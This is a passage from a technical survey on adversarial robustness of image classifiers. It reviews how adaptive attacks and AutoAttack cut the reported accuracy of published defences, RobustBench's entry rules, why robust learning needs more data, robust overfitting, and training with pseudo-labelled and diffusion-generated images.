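The first seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly. They cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans each image with a generative model, from a reported 46% to 9%. Accuracy with random resizing fell from 32.8% to zero, although its designers had dismissed an attack that covered more random choices as computationally impossible.

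Both defences that held up were forms of adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 47% accuracy at a perturbation budget of almost exactly 8/255, in line with their claims. The cascade version held up only because its designers had claimed little. They reported 16% accuracy at ε = 0.015, where Mądry and colleagues' method gives over 70%.

Adding another defence to adversarial training could make a network less robust. An adversarially trained network with thermometer encoding had 80% accuracy against its designers' attack but 30% against that of Athalye and colleagues, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone. The designers' own results had suggested that their attack was too weak, because adversarial examples made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, and a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that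 beats an iterative one, or an attack that fails to bring accuracy to zero even when the perturbation size is unlimited. Mądry and colleagues had run all of these checks on their own defence.

Combining weak defences did not work either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combinations, including an ensemble of detectors, were not much harder to beat than their individual parts.

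### Adaptive tests that were not strong enough

Almost no defence paper in 2017 included an adaptive attack. About a third did in 2018, and by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, checked whether this had solved the problem. They picked thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and defeated all of them with techniques that already existed. Most ended up no more robust than a baseline model, though accuracy did not always reach zero. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results, at about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where ε was 0.01:

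| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (generative version) | 55% | 37% |

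Some of the original tests had stopped too early. Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to make different errors, had been tested with ten small steps of PGD. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250, and 7% when the attack was repeated three times. A different type of attack succeeded on the remaining images.

The mistake in testing asymmetrical adversarial training was harder to spot, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected the defence to hold. The defence trains one detector per class, and its generative version picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. The designers' attack raised the highest score among the wrong classes, but the true class's score could rise just as much, leaving the answer unchanged. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time and pushed its score above all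 the others.

Three of the defences in the table (k-winners-take-all, ME-Net and the asymmetrical detectors) were less robust than ordinary adversarial training, although all three included some form of it. If an added component prevents the training attack from finding harmful changes, the network trains on harmless ones, much as in catastrophic overfitting.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. They also don't dismiss the ideas themselves. For example, ME-Net randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image. They found that a network trained this way, without adversarial training, kept about 10% accuracy under attack even with the reconstruction step removed, while an ordinary network would have kept essentially none.

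### AutoAttack on earlier defences

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein aimed only to provide a minimum test for any new defence, and they ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one of 49 models without randomness. The median gap was about 4 percentage points, but the gap exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. Most papers had therefore overstated robustness moderately, while a minority had reported robustness that was largely absent.

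The re-test also changed the ranking. Of the two models with the highest reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, one fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and the other from 66.9% to 26.93%, which put both below Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%. TRADES fell only from 56.43% to 53.08%. All the most robust models used some form of adversarial training, and the best one, at 59.53%, had also trained on additional images.

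Defences with a random component did worse. Croce and Hein made nine such comparisons, using averaged gradients, and accuracy fell by more than 10 points in seven of them.

AutoAttack can still miss many adversarial examples. It lowered one k-winners-take-all network's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack on the same network from 30 starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues used a tailored attack on a different network with the same defence and reduced its accuracy to 0.16%.

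Adversarially trained networks need the same checks for hidden gradients as any other network. The CIFAR-10 results suggest that Mądry and colleagues' network does not hide its gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left it at 53.10% accuracy, while the gradient-based attacks brought it to about 44–45%. On MNIST, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks, at 88.56% against 90.57% for the next best, which is one of the warning signs above. But the whole suite lowered the reported MNIST figure by only about a point. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) also cites later work showing that TRADES can mask gradients at some settings of β, batch size and learning rate.

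### RobustBench and its entry rules

In 2020, Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, an ongoing leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to compare models. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes it as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. RobustBench's maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models themselves. They list clean and robust accuracy, note any lower figure that another attack has produced, and mark models that used extra data. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks, the software warns that the result may be unreliable.

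An entry needs a public paper, and its designers must normally share the trained model. The model itself must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero.
- It involves no randomness when it classifies an image.
- It does not run an optimisation loop when it classifies an image.

These conditions closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. Croce and colleagues argue that no standard attack works reliably on the excluded models, so each would need its own time-consuming adaptive attack. A randomised model may also give different answers for the same image, so the definition of robust accuracy has to change. Croce and colleagues preferred reliable figures to an open competition, but they acknowledge "a potential bias in our leaderboard" and plan to relax the rules if good standard tests appear.

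When Croce and colleagues published their paper, the top-ranked defences against ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks were all variants of PGD adversarial training, with additions such as extra data and weight averaging. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* connects this to the ranking rules, which exclude randomness and optimisation loops and so leave competitive models that rely on adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore ranks highest partly because the rules exclude some alternatives, such as purification defences that clean images with a random process.

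The leaderboard's rules do not require adversarial training. They accept any deterministic network with ordinary gradients, however it was trained, and within that large class adversarial training has produced the most robust models. The defences that the rules exclude have done poorly in attack studies. Every ICLR 2018 defence that relied on obfuscated gradients failed at least partly, and most of the randomised models that Croce and Hein tested lost a large part of their reported robustness. These results are a good reason to distrust a high figure for such a defence until someone has attacked it seriously. They do not show that the whole category is hopeless, and Croce and colleagues say that randomness can improve robustness. The rules seem justified, as long as nobody reads the leaderboard as a comparison of all possible defences.

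The leaderboard also leaves out sparse attacks, which change only a few pixels, as Scionis and colleagues note.

### What "de facto standard" means

Researchers who call adversarial training the de facto standard mean that it is the general method that best withstands attacks on fixed benchmarks. It works with many kinds of network and has survived years of attempts to break it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as empirically robust, but says that it scales poorly with model size and does not transfer between threat models.

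Adversarial training became the default defence without a proof that it works. Mądry and colleagues supported their conjecture about PGD only with experiments. Certified defences come with proofs, but they often do worse than adversarial training under actual attacks or take much longer to classify an image.

Calling adversarial training the default defence does not imply that companies widely use it in their products. The studies above tested research models on public datasets and provide no evidence of such wide use. Talluri reviewed nine sources on robustness testing and found no field studies of adversarial incidents in deployed systems.

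## Why robust classifiers need more data, and what extra real images gave

Adversarial training outlasted other defences, but it leaves a network far more robust on its training images than on new ones. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it classified almost every training image correctly but only 47% of test images. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so the shortfall was mostly in robustness.

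Schmidt and colleagues suspected that 50,000 images are enough to train an accurate classifier but too few to train a robust one. They tested the idea on artificial data, where they could prove how many examples a learner needs.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

In their Gaussian model, each input is a list x of d numbers, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The +1 class is centred on a hidden list θ and the −1 class on −θ. Each x is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every entry.

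The list θ has Euclidean length √d, so its typical entry has size 1. The noise σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). For d = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, d^(1/4) is about 7.4, so the noise in one entry can be several times larger than the signal. The attacker may change each entry by up to ε.

One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. A linear classifier with weights w = yx has, with high probability, an error of at most 1%. To get the robust error down to 1%, the learner can average yx over n examples, where n is a constant times ε²√d. (This applies for ε up to 1/4. If ε is below about d^(−1/4)/4, one example still suffices.)

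Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 1/2, about the same as always guessing one class. For a fixed ε, the number of examples must therefore grow roughly as √d.

The gap arises because noise in the weights mostly cancels in the clean score but adds up under attack. Suppose d = 3,072, σ = 3.7, ε = 0.25 and every entry of θ is +1 or −1. With weights from one example, the score of a new input, counted as positive when it favours the right class, averages 3,072 with a standard deviation of about 810, so errors are very rare. An attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and most of that sum is noise. The attack removes about 2,350, leaving an average of about 720, and nearly a fifth of inputs are misclassified. Averaging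 four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attack removes only about 1,300 and errors are very rare again.

The square root of 3,072 is about 55, so the theorem suggests that robust classifiers need tens of times as much data as ordinary ones when the data has as many dimensions as CIFAR-10. For ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions, the square root is about 388. These figures describe how the requirement grows with dimension. The actual number also depends on ε² and on constants that the theorem leaves open, so we cannot use it to calculate how many photographs a real network needs. In the example above, ε²√d is about 3.5, and four examples were enough.

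The proof of the lower bound relies on the fact that, after a few noisy examples, the learner's best estimate of θ is small in every entry. If no entry exceeds ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of the +1 class and add it to inputs of the −1 class, which makes the two classes look identical given what the learner has seen. The same change works against every algorithm trained on those examples. The weights θ would give a robust classifier, but the learner has too little information to find them.

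Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on real images when they trained on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

### A threshold in place of more data

The same paper contains a second model, in which changing the classifier removes the need for more data. Each entry of the input is +1 or −1, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture. The two classes have opposite hidden patterns, and each entry of an example matches its class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). If the constant is 1 and d = 3,072, an entry matches about 63% of the time.

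As before, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, but a linear classifier needs roughly √d examples to be robust when the budget is about as large as τ. If the budget exceeds 3τ, no linear classifier can have a small robust error, however much data it is trained on.

A step added before the linear classifier can replace every non-negative entry with +1 and every negative entry with −1. An attacker with a budget below 1 can move an entry from 1 to 0.2 but cannot change its sign, so the step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example is then also 99% accurate under attack.

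Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of a network with fixed thresholds and tested it on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. The network then needed significantly fewer images to become robust. At ε = 0.1, a network with thresholds came close to the best robustness then known, even with ordinary training. The original network could have learned the same thresholds, so fixing them only reduced its flexibility. On CIFAR-10, where pixel values vary continuously, thresholds made no significant difference.

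The argument that robustness needs more data usually starts from this paper, which also shows that a suitable architecture can substitute for the extra data. However, the right architecture depends on the data. Thresholds work on binary inputs because they discard only what the attacker can change, and nobody has found an equally simple step for photographs.

### When more data does not help

Later theory shows that the gap depends on the kind of guarantee. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, study how many examples a learner needs if the data may follow any distribution. That number depends on the VC dimension of the family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. They prove that, up to a constant factor, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, whatever changes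 the attacker may make.

This does not contradict the Gaussian result. The linear classifiers used there have a VC dimension of d, so when d is 3,072 the worst-case guarantee requires thousands of examples for both ordinary and robust learning. The gap appears because the Gaussian model makes ordinary accuracy unusually easy to achieve, and robust accuracy less so.

The new guarantee also does not apply to a single adversarially trained model. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that for some very simple families of classifiers, no method that returns one member of the family can learn robustly, no matter how much data it gets. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, avoids this limit with bagging, which trains many models on random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's method is similar. An attacker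 may be able to fool any one model, but needs a single change that fools at least half of them at once.

Montasser proves that in the worst case the number of models the vote needs grows exponentially with the VC dimension, and that extra examples cannot make up for having fewer models. Both papers also assume that training finds the classifier with the fewest errors under attack on its training data, which PGD only approximates. Still, the papers suggest that changing what the learner outputs may matter as much as giving it more data.

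Extra data can even hurt clean accuracy. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that a larger training set can widen the difference in clean accuracy between a robust model and an ordinary one. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) finds that more data may raise a robust model's clean accuracy, lower it, or make it fall and then recover, depending on the attacker's strength. Both papers study simplified models and measure accuracy on unaltered inputs, so they don't show whether more data improves robust accuracy.

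### Robust overfitting

We would expect a network to start memorising a training set that is too small. In ordinary training this does surprisingly little harm, and practitioners usually train for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it does more harm in adversarial training.

They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment and measured robust accuracy on the test set throughout, using ten-step PGD. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, dropped sharply after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8%. It then declined for the rest of the run and ended at 48.6%, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting, and it appeared on every dataset they tried:

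| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves but did not stop the decline, and the best point was worse. Networks of every width tested also overfitted, although wider ones were generally more robust. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the overfitting is severe at large perturbation budgets and much milder at 2/255.

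The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from before the decline. The 56.6% robust accuracy reported for TRADES on CIFAR-10 came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached 57.7% on the same twenty-step test. TRADES had appeared to beat Mądry and colleagues' network because it was stopped at its peak, while theirs was trained past its own. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the recent methods.

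Choosing a checkpoint by its test accuracy is a form of cheating, since a real user has no test labels. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop training a smaller network, a ResNet-18. It reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

They also tried standard methods for reducing overfitting on the ResNet-18. When training ran to the end, penalties on large weights and two ways of varying the training images gave robust accuracy of 45–51%, all below the result from early stopping. Combining these methods with early stopping added little. Only adding 500,000 images clearly helped, raising robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

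Early stopping avoids the damage from robust overfitting but does not remove its cause. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training, and cites studies that link it to networks memorising examples they cannot classify robustly. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and Cao, 2024) proves that a large enough network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the attack budget is suitable. The proof constructs such networks by hand, so it does not show that training would find one.

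### Robust self-training

Labelled images are expensive because people have to label them. In 2019, three groups independently showed that unlabelled images can improve robustness. All three used an idea already present in the TRADES loss, that a network can learn to keep its predictions stable under attack without true labels. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) trained for this stability on unlabelled images, using the network's current predictions as the labels.

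Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, fixed the labels in advance, in a procedure called robust self-training:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to assign a label to every unlabelled image. These guesses are called pseudo-labels.
3. Train a new network adversarially on all the images, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were correct.

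The first classifier does not need to be robust, because it receives only clean images. On CIFAR-10 it was right 96.0% of the time.

Carmon and colleagues proved that this works in the Gaussian model. The learner needs only as many labelled examples as ordinary accuracy requires, and the rest can be unlabelled. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a version in which a single label is enough.

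Wrong pseudo-labels do limited damage in this model. Suppose two thirds of the pseudo-labels are right. When the learner averages each example multiplied by its pseudo-label, the right ones contribute 2/3 of θ and the wrong ones subtract 1/3, leaving about θ/3 plus noise that shrinks as the data grows. Multiplying a linear classifier's weights by a positive number doesn't change its decisions, so θ/3 works as well as θ.

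### Half a million extra images

For the main experiment, Carmon and colleagues took images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures gathered from search engines. CIFAR-10 is a small, hand-labelled part of it. Most of the collection falls outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so they trained a classifier to recognise those classes plus an eleventh for everything else. They removed near-copies of the test images, then took the 50,000 images per class that the classifier was most confident about. The selection was imperfect, and many of the images chosen as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

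They trained a WRN-28-10 on these 500,000 images and the original 50,000, using the TRADES loss. It kept 62.5% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack at 8/255, compared with 55.4% for the published TRADES network. Clean accuracy also rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. The network later scored 59.53% under AutoAttack, the best result in Croce and Hein's re-test. Adversarial training was still necessary, because ordinary training on the same images and pseudo-labels gave 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% under attack.

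The improvement seems to come from the extra images. Carmon and colleagues saw no robust overfitting when they used them, but their network trained without them overfitted and reached only 54.1% with early stopping.

They used SVHN to measure how much the missing labels mattered, since it comes with 531,000 additional images that do have labels. These are the robust accuracies at 4/255:

| Training data | Robust accuracy |
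|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled images | 75.3% |
| The same, plus 531,000 images with pseudo-labels | 86.0% |
| The same, plus 531,000 images with true labels | 86.4% |

Almost all of the gain came from the images rather than their labels. Uesato and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised it to 54.1%, and including their true labels raised it only to 55.5%.

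Uesato and colleagues also tested less accurate pseudo-labels by training the first classifier on fewer images. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. Even with 48% wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by almost as much as the share of wrong labels rose.

### Which images, and how many

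Extra images help more when they resemble the original ones. Carmon and colleagues replaced varying shares of their 500,000 images with random pictures from the same collection. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half the images were relevant, and about 80% relevant images did nearly as well as the full set. Entirely random pictures gave almost no gain.

In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, adding too many images reduced accuracy under attack. They selected images from the same collection with a simpler filter, and tested 34-layer networks against a strong attack that targets each wrong class in turn. TRADES without extra images scored 52.58%. Accuracy was 52.64% with 100,000 extra images, 53.35% with 200,000, and 48.99% with 500,000. They attributed the drop to the larger number of unsuitable images. Carmon and colleagues had gained from adding 500,000 images. Their eleventh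 class for unrelated pictures may explain the difference, although the two groups' training methods also differed.

The size of the gain also depends on the attack. With 200,000 extra images, Uesato and colleagues' network led TRADES by 5.07 points under a twenty-step attack but by only 0.77 points under the stronger one. They noticed that the network now fit even its training images poorly, and a network of 106 layers raised robust accuracy to 56.30%. They did not train a network of that depth without the extra images, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. Still, the result suggests that a network must be larger to make use of a larger dataset.

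The benefit of each additional image also shrinks. In Carmon and colleagues' tests, 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000. They warned against extrapolating from this, because they had not adjusted the training settings for each amount, and the collection had few suitable images left.

The best-known demonstration of what extra real images can do relied on 80 Million Tiny Images, which is no longer available. Its creators at MIT and New York University took it offline in mid-2020 after Vinay Uday Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and misogynistic labels in it. According to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*, nearly 2,000 images were labelled with the same racial slur, and the collection included sexual photographs taken without consent. Gizmodo Australia reported that the creators said they would not put the dataset back because it was too large,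 and its pictures too small, for anyone to check by hand. They asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

### When augmentation helps

Data augmentation offers variety without outside images, by altering the training images in ways that should not change their labels. The usual form on CIFAR-10 pads the image by four pixels on each side and cuts out a random 32 by 32 square. Three stronger forms are common in ordinary training:

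- Cutout blanks out a patch of the image.
- CutMix replaces a patch with part of another image.
- MixUp blends two whole images, like a double exposure.

Data augmentations such as Cutout and MixUp had given disappointing results in adversarial training. Rice and colleagues found that neither did better than early stopping. Carmon and colleagues found that Cutout improved a badly overfitted network by 3.7 points, but the network still did worse than one whose training was stopped early.

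Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that augmentation improves robustness when combined with weight averaging. On a WRN-28-10 with ordinary cropping, averaging raised robust accuracy only from 53.66% to 54.44%. CutMix alone brought no gain, scoring about 52.5%, but CutMix with averaging reached 57.50%.

Rebuffi and colleagues explain this by likening the averaged network to a committee of its earlier versions. A committee does best when its members are equally good but make different mistakes. CutMix stops robust overfitting, so later versions are as robust as earlier ones. The versions also make different mistakes. When the researchers compared three from one run on the 10,000 test images, each made about 890 errors that neither of the others made. With cropping alone, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, and averaging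 over too many of them makes the averaged network less robust. This explanation resembles Montasser's majority vote, though neither paper draws the parallel.

The type of augmentation also matters. With weight averaging, MixUp gained only 0.91 points over cropping, while CutMix gained 3.06. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that MixUp's blending destroys fine detail across the whole image, while CutMix preserves it within each patch. CutMix helped less on SVHN (0.49 points), where images often contain several digits and a pasted patch can easily confuse them. On a ResNet-18, CutMix raised robust accuracy by 1.76 points but lowered clean accuracy from 83.12% to 80.57%. A ResNet-34 also lost clean accuracy, but the WideResNets improved on both measures.

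Their largest network, a WRN-70-16, reached 60.07% with CutMix and no outside images. Carmon and colleagues' network scored slightly lower, at 59.53%, but has only 36 million weights, compared with 267 million. A network of the same size as Carmon's reached 57.50% with CutMix and averaging, so augmentation made up for much of the missing data but not all of it. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the work, also added images from a generative model trained without outside data, and reached 64.20%.

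## Training on images made by generative models

A generative model is a program that produces new images resembling its training data. Rebuffi and colleagues reached their 64.20% using images from a generative model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) developed the method fully and proposed it as a replacement for the withdrawn 80 Million Tiny Images dataset. By 2023, according to Wang and colleagues, every top-ranked CIFAR model on RobustBench that used no outside data relied on generated images.

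### The recipe

The method has six steps:

1. Train a generative model on the original training set alone.
2. Sample new images from it, usually a million or more.
3. Label them. Some generators take a class as input, so each image comes with a label. For the others, an ordinary classifier supplies pseudo-labels, as in robust self-training.
4. Optionally, discard the images that a classifier scores lowest.
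5. Fill every training batch with a fixed mixture of real and generated images.
6. Attack both kinds of image and update the weights, as in any adversarial training.

The training loss is α times the loss on adversarially perturbed real images plus (1 − α) times the loss on adversarially perturbed generated images. Setting α = 1 gives plain adversarial training.

Most work uses diffusion models as generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in many small steps.

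Wang and colleagues generated 5 million images for CIFAR-10, scored each with an ordinary classifier, and kept the top fifth of every class, which left 1 million. They did not filter larger sets. Real images made up 30% of each batch when the generated set had 1 million images and 20% when it was larger.

Each epoch contains 50,000 images, real and generated combined, so adding generated data does not lengthen training. In a run of 400 epochs with 30% real images, the network trains on each real image about 120 times instead of 400, and on each of the million generated images about 14 times.

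### Crude images already help

Gowal and colleagues began with a deliberately poor generator. For each class, they reduced each of the 5,000 training images to 200 numbers, fitted a Gaussian distribution to those numbers, sampled from it, and converted the samples back into images. The resulting images were extremely blurry, but training with a million of them raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 from 54.44% to 55.37%, with 80% real images in each batch. The gain is small, a little over twice the standard deviation between runs, but every proportion of real images from 50% to 90% gave some improvement.

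To explain this, Gowal and colleagues worked out conditions under which training on generated images would be as good as training on the true distribution. If the network has limited capacity, two conditions are enough:

- The classifier that supplies the labels is right on every realistic image.
- The generator produces images with the same probabilities as the real world does.

A network of unlimited capacity can fit every image in its training data, so it doesn't matter how often each kind appears. Two weaker conditions can then replace the second condition. The generator must give every region of realistic images some probability, however small, and it must never produce an altered version of a realistic image that the labelling classifier mislabels. Blurry Gaussian samples come much closer to meeting these conditions.

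No real experiment satisfies the conditions exactly, so Gowal and colleagues measured how much violating them matters. Bad labels did limited harm. A WRN-28-10 trained on good generated images reached 58.15% when the classifier that labelled them was 74.47% accurate, and 60.73% when it was 95.68% accurate.

Model capacity mattered more when the generator was poor. One test used another generator's output as the "real" data and trained models on a mixture of 99% Gaussian blur and 1% "real" images from all ten classes. A WRN-70-16 beat a ResNet-18 by 17.37 points. A bigger network can partly make up for a bad generator, so improving the data and improving the model are not fully separate approaches.

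### How close generated images must be to real ones

Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a bound on how much robustness a classifier can lose between generated and real data. They define the average robustness Rob(h, D) of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an input to the nearest point that h gets wrong. For real data D and generated data D̃ with the same share of each class,

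|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃).

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. Within each class, generated images are paired with real ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible, and these minimum averages are then averaged over the classes.

The bound follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose a generated image lies at distance r from the nearest error and distance s from the real image it is paired with. An attacker starting from the real image can reach the same error by moving at most r + s. The same argument works with the two images swapped, so the average robustness on real images and on generated images differs by at most the average of s.

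The result holds for every classifier, but it is hard to apply because this distance is difficult to compute from samples. Sehwag and colleagues therefore trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker altered both. If small changes are enough to make the two kinds look alike, the distributions are close. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the network's accuracy and 50% as the attacker is allowed larger changes. They prove that the Wasserstein distance is at least four times ARC. This is only a lower bound, so a small ARC does not guarantee that the distance is small.

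As a practical guide, ARC did well. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on a million images from each of seven generators, with no real images at all, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 images. ARC ranked all seven correctly. The usual quality score, FID, did not. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the mean and covariance of features that a standard network computes for real and generated images, and lower is better. These are four of the seven:

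| Training images | FID | ARC | Robust accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real images | – | – | 48.7% |
| DDPM | 3.17 | 0.06 | 53.1% |
| StyleGAN | 2.92 | 0.32 | 45.0% |
| WGAN-ALP | 12.96 | 1.09 | 43.5% |
| DiffBigGAN | 4.61 | 1.55 | 32.4% |

DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model) is an early diffusion model. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which are trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. Training on a million DDPM images worked better than training on the 50,000 real images used to train DDPM. StyleGAN had the best FID of all seven generators, but its images were worse for training than the real ones.

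When Sehwag and colleagues added DDPM images to the real training images, a WRN-34-10's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 53.1% to 60.6%, and its clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.0%. Certified accuracy also improved, which hidden gradients cannot explain. At an ℓ2 budget of 110/255, it rose from 58.6% to 66.2% with 10 million generated images, compared with 63.8% with Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 real images.

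### From DDPM to EDM

Gowal and colleagues trained on up to 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.11% with a WRN-70-16. Wang and colleagues kept almost the same training procedure but replaced DDPM with EDM (elucidating diffusion model), a newer diffusion model with an FID of 1.97 or below. The two models' images look the same to the eye.

Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images and reached 63.35% accuracy. Another group had reached 61.51% with a million DDPM images, the same network and equally long training. Better images explain only part of the difference, because EDM takes the class as an input. When Wang and colleagues ran EDM without classes and labelled the images afterwards, accuracy was 62.45%.

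They then varied the number of generated images, with everything else fixed at 400 epochs:

| Generated images | AutoAttack accuracy, best checkpoint | AutoAttack accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
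| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Robust overfitting lowers accuracy by nine points in the first row of the table and is gone with 500,000 images. Early stopping then has almost no benefit, and longer training improves accuracy. With 20 million images and larger batches, final accuracy rose from 63.84% after 400 epochs to 67.30% after 2,400.

The gains in the table are small beyond 500,000 images. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the network, but the length of training probably matters as well. A run of 400 epochs draws only about 14 million generated images, so it never uses most of a 50-million-image set.

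Wang and colleagues varied the number of denoising steps to test the effect of image quality. Five steps gave an FID of 35.54 and a robust accuracy of 57.78%, ten steps gave 2.48 and 62.81%, and twenty gave 1.82 and 63.35%. They conclude that a lower FID leads to higher robustness. That is clearly true of the drop from 35.54 to 2.48. Below that, the effect is slight, and labels can outweigh it. The ten-step images, which were generated for specified classes, gave higher robust accuracy than the best images generated without classes (62.45%), even though those had a lower FID of 1.96.

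The change of generator helped on all four datasets. These are AutoAttack accuracies at 8/255:

| Dataset and network | No generated images | Best earlier result with DDPM | Best result with EDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 66.11% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 30.03% | 34.64% | 42.67% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 61.09% | 64.01% |
| TinyImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 21.56% | 26.66% | 31.30% |

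On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy also rose to 93.25%, and the model beat every RobustBench entry at the time, including those trained on outside images. Both generators in the TinyImageNet row had been trained on the full ImageNet. An EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone raised robust accuracy only to 23.40%, so most of the gain in that row came from the generators' extra training images.

### The puzzle of no new information

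Adding generated images to the training set improves robustness more than adding half a million real images did, even though the generated images contain no new information about real frogs and trucks. Each one depends only on the original 50,000 training images and some random numbers.

Generated images may improve robustness because adversarial training fails to extract all the information in its training set, and a generator extracts some of what is left. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022) made this precise for simple models in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?*. They split the error of a classifier trained with generated data into a part due to wrong pseudo-labels and a part due to the gap between generated and real images.

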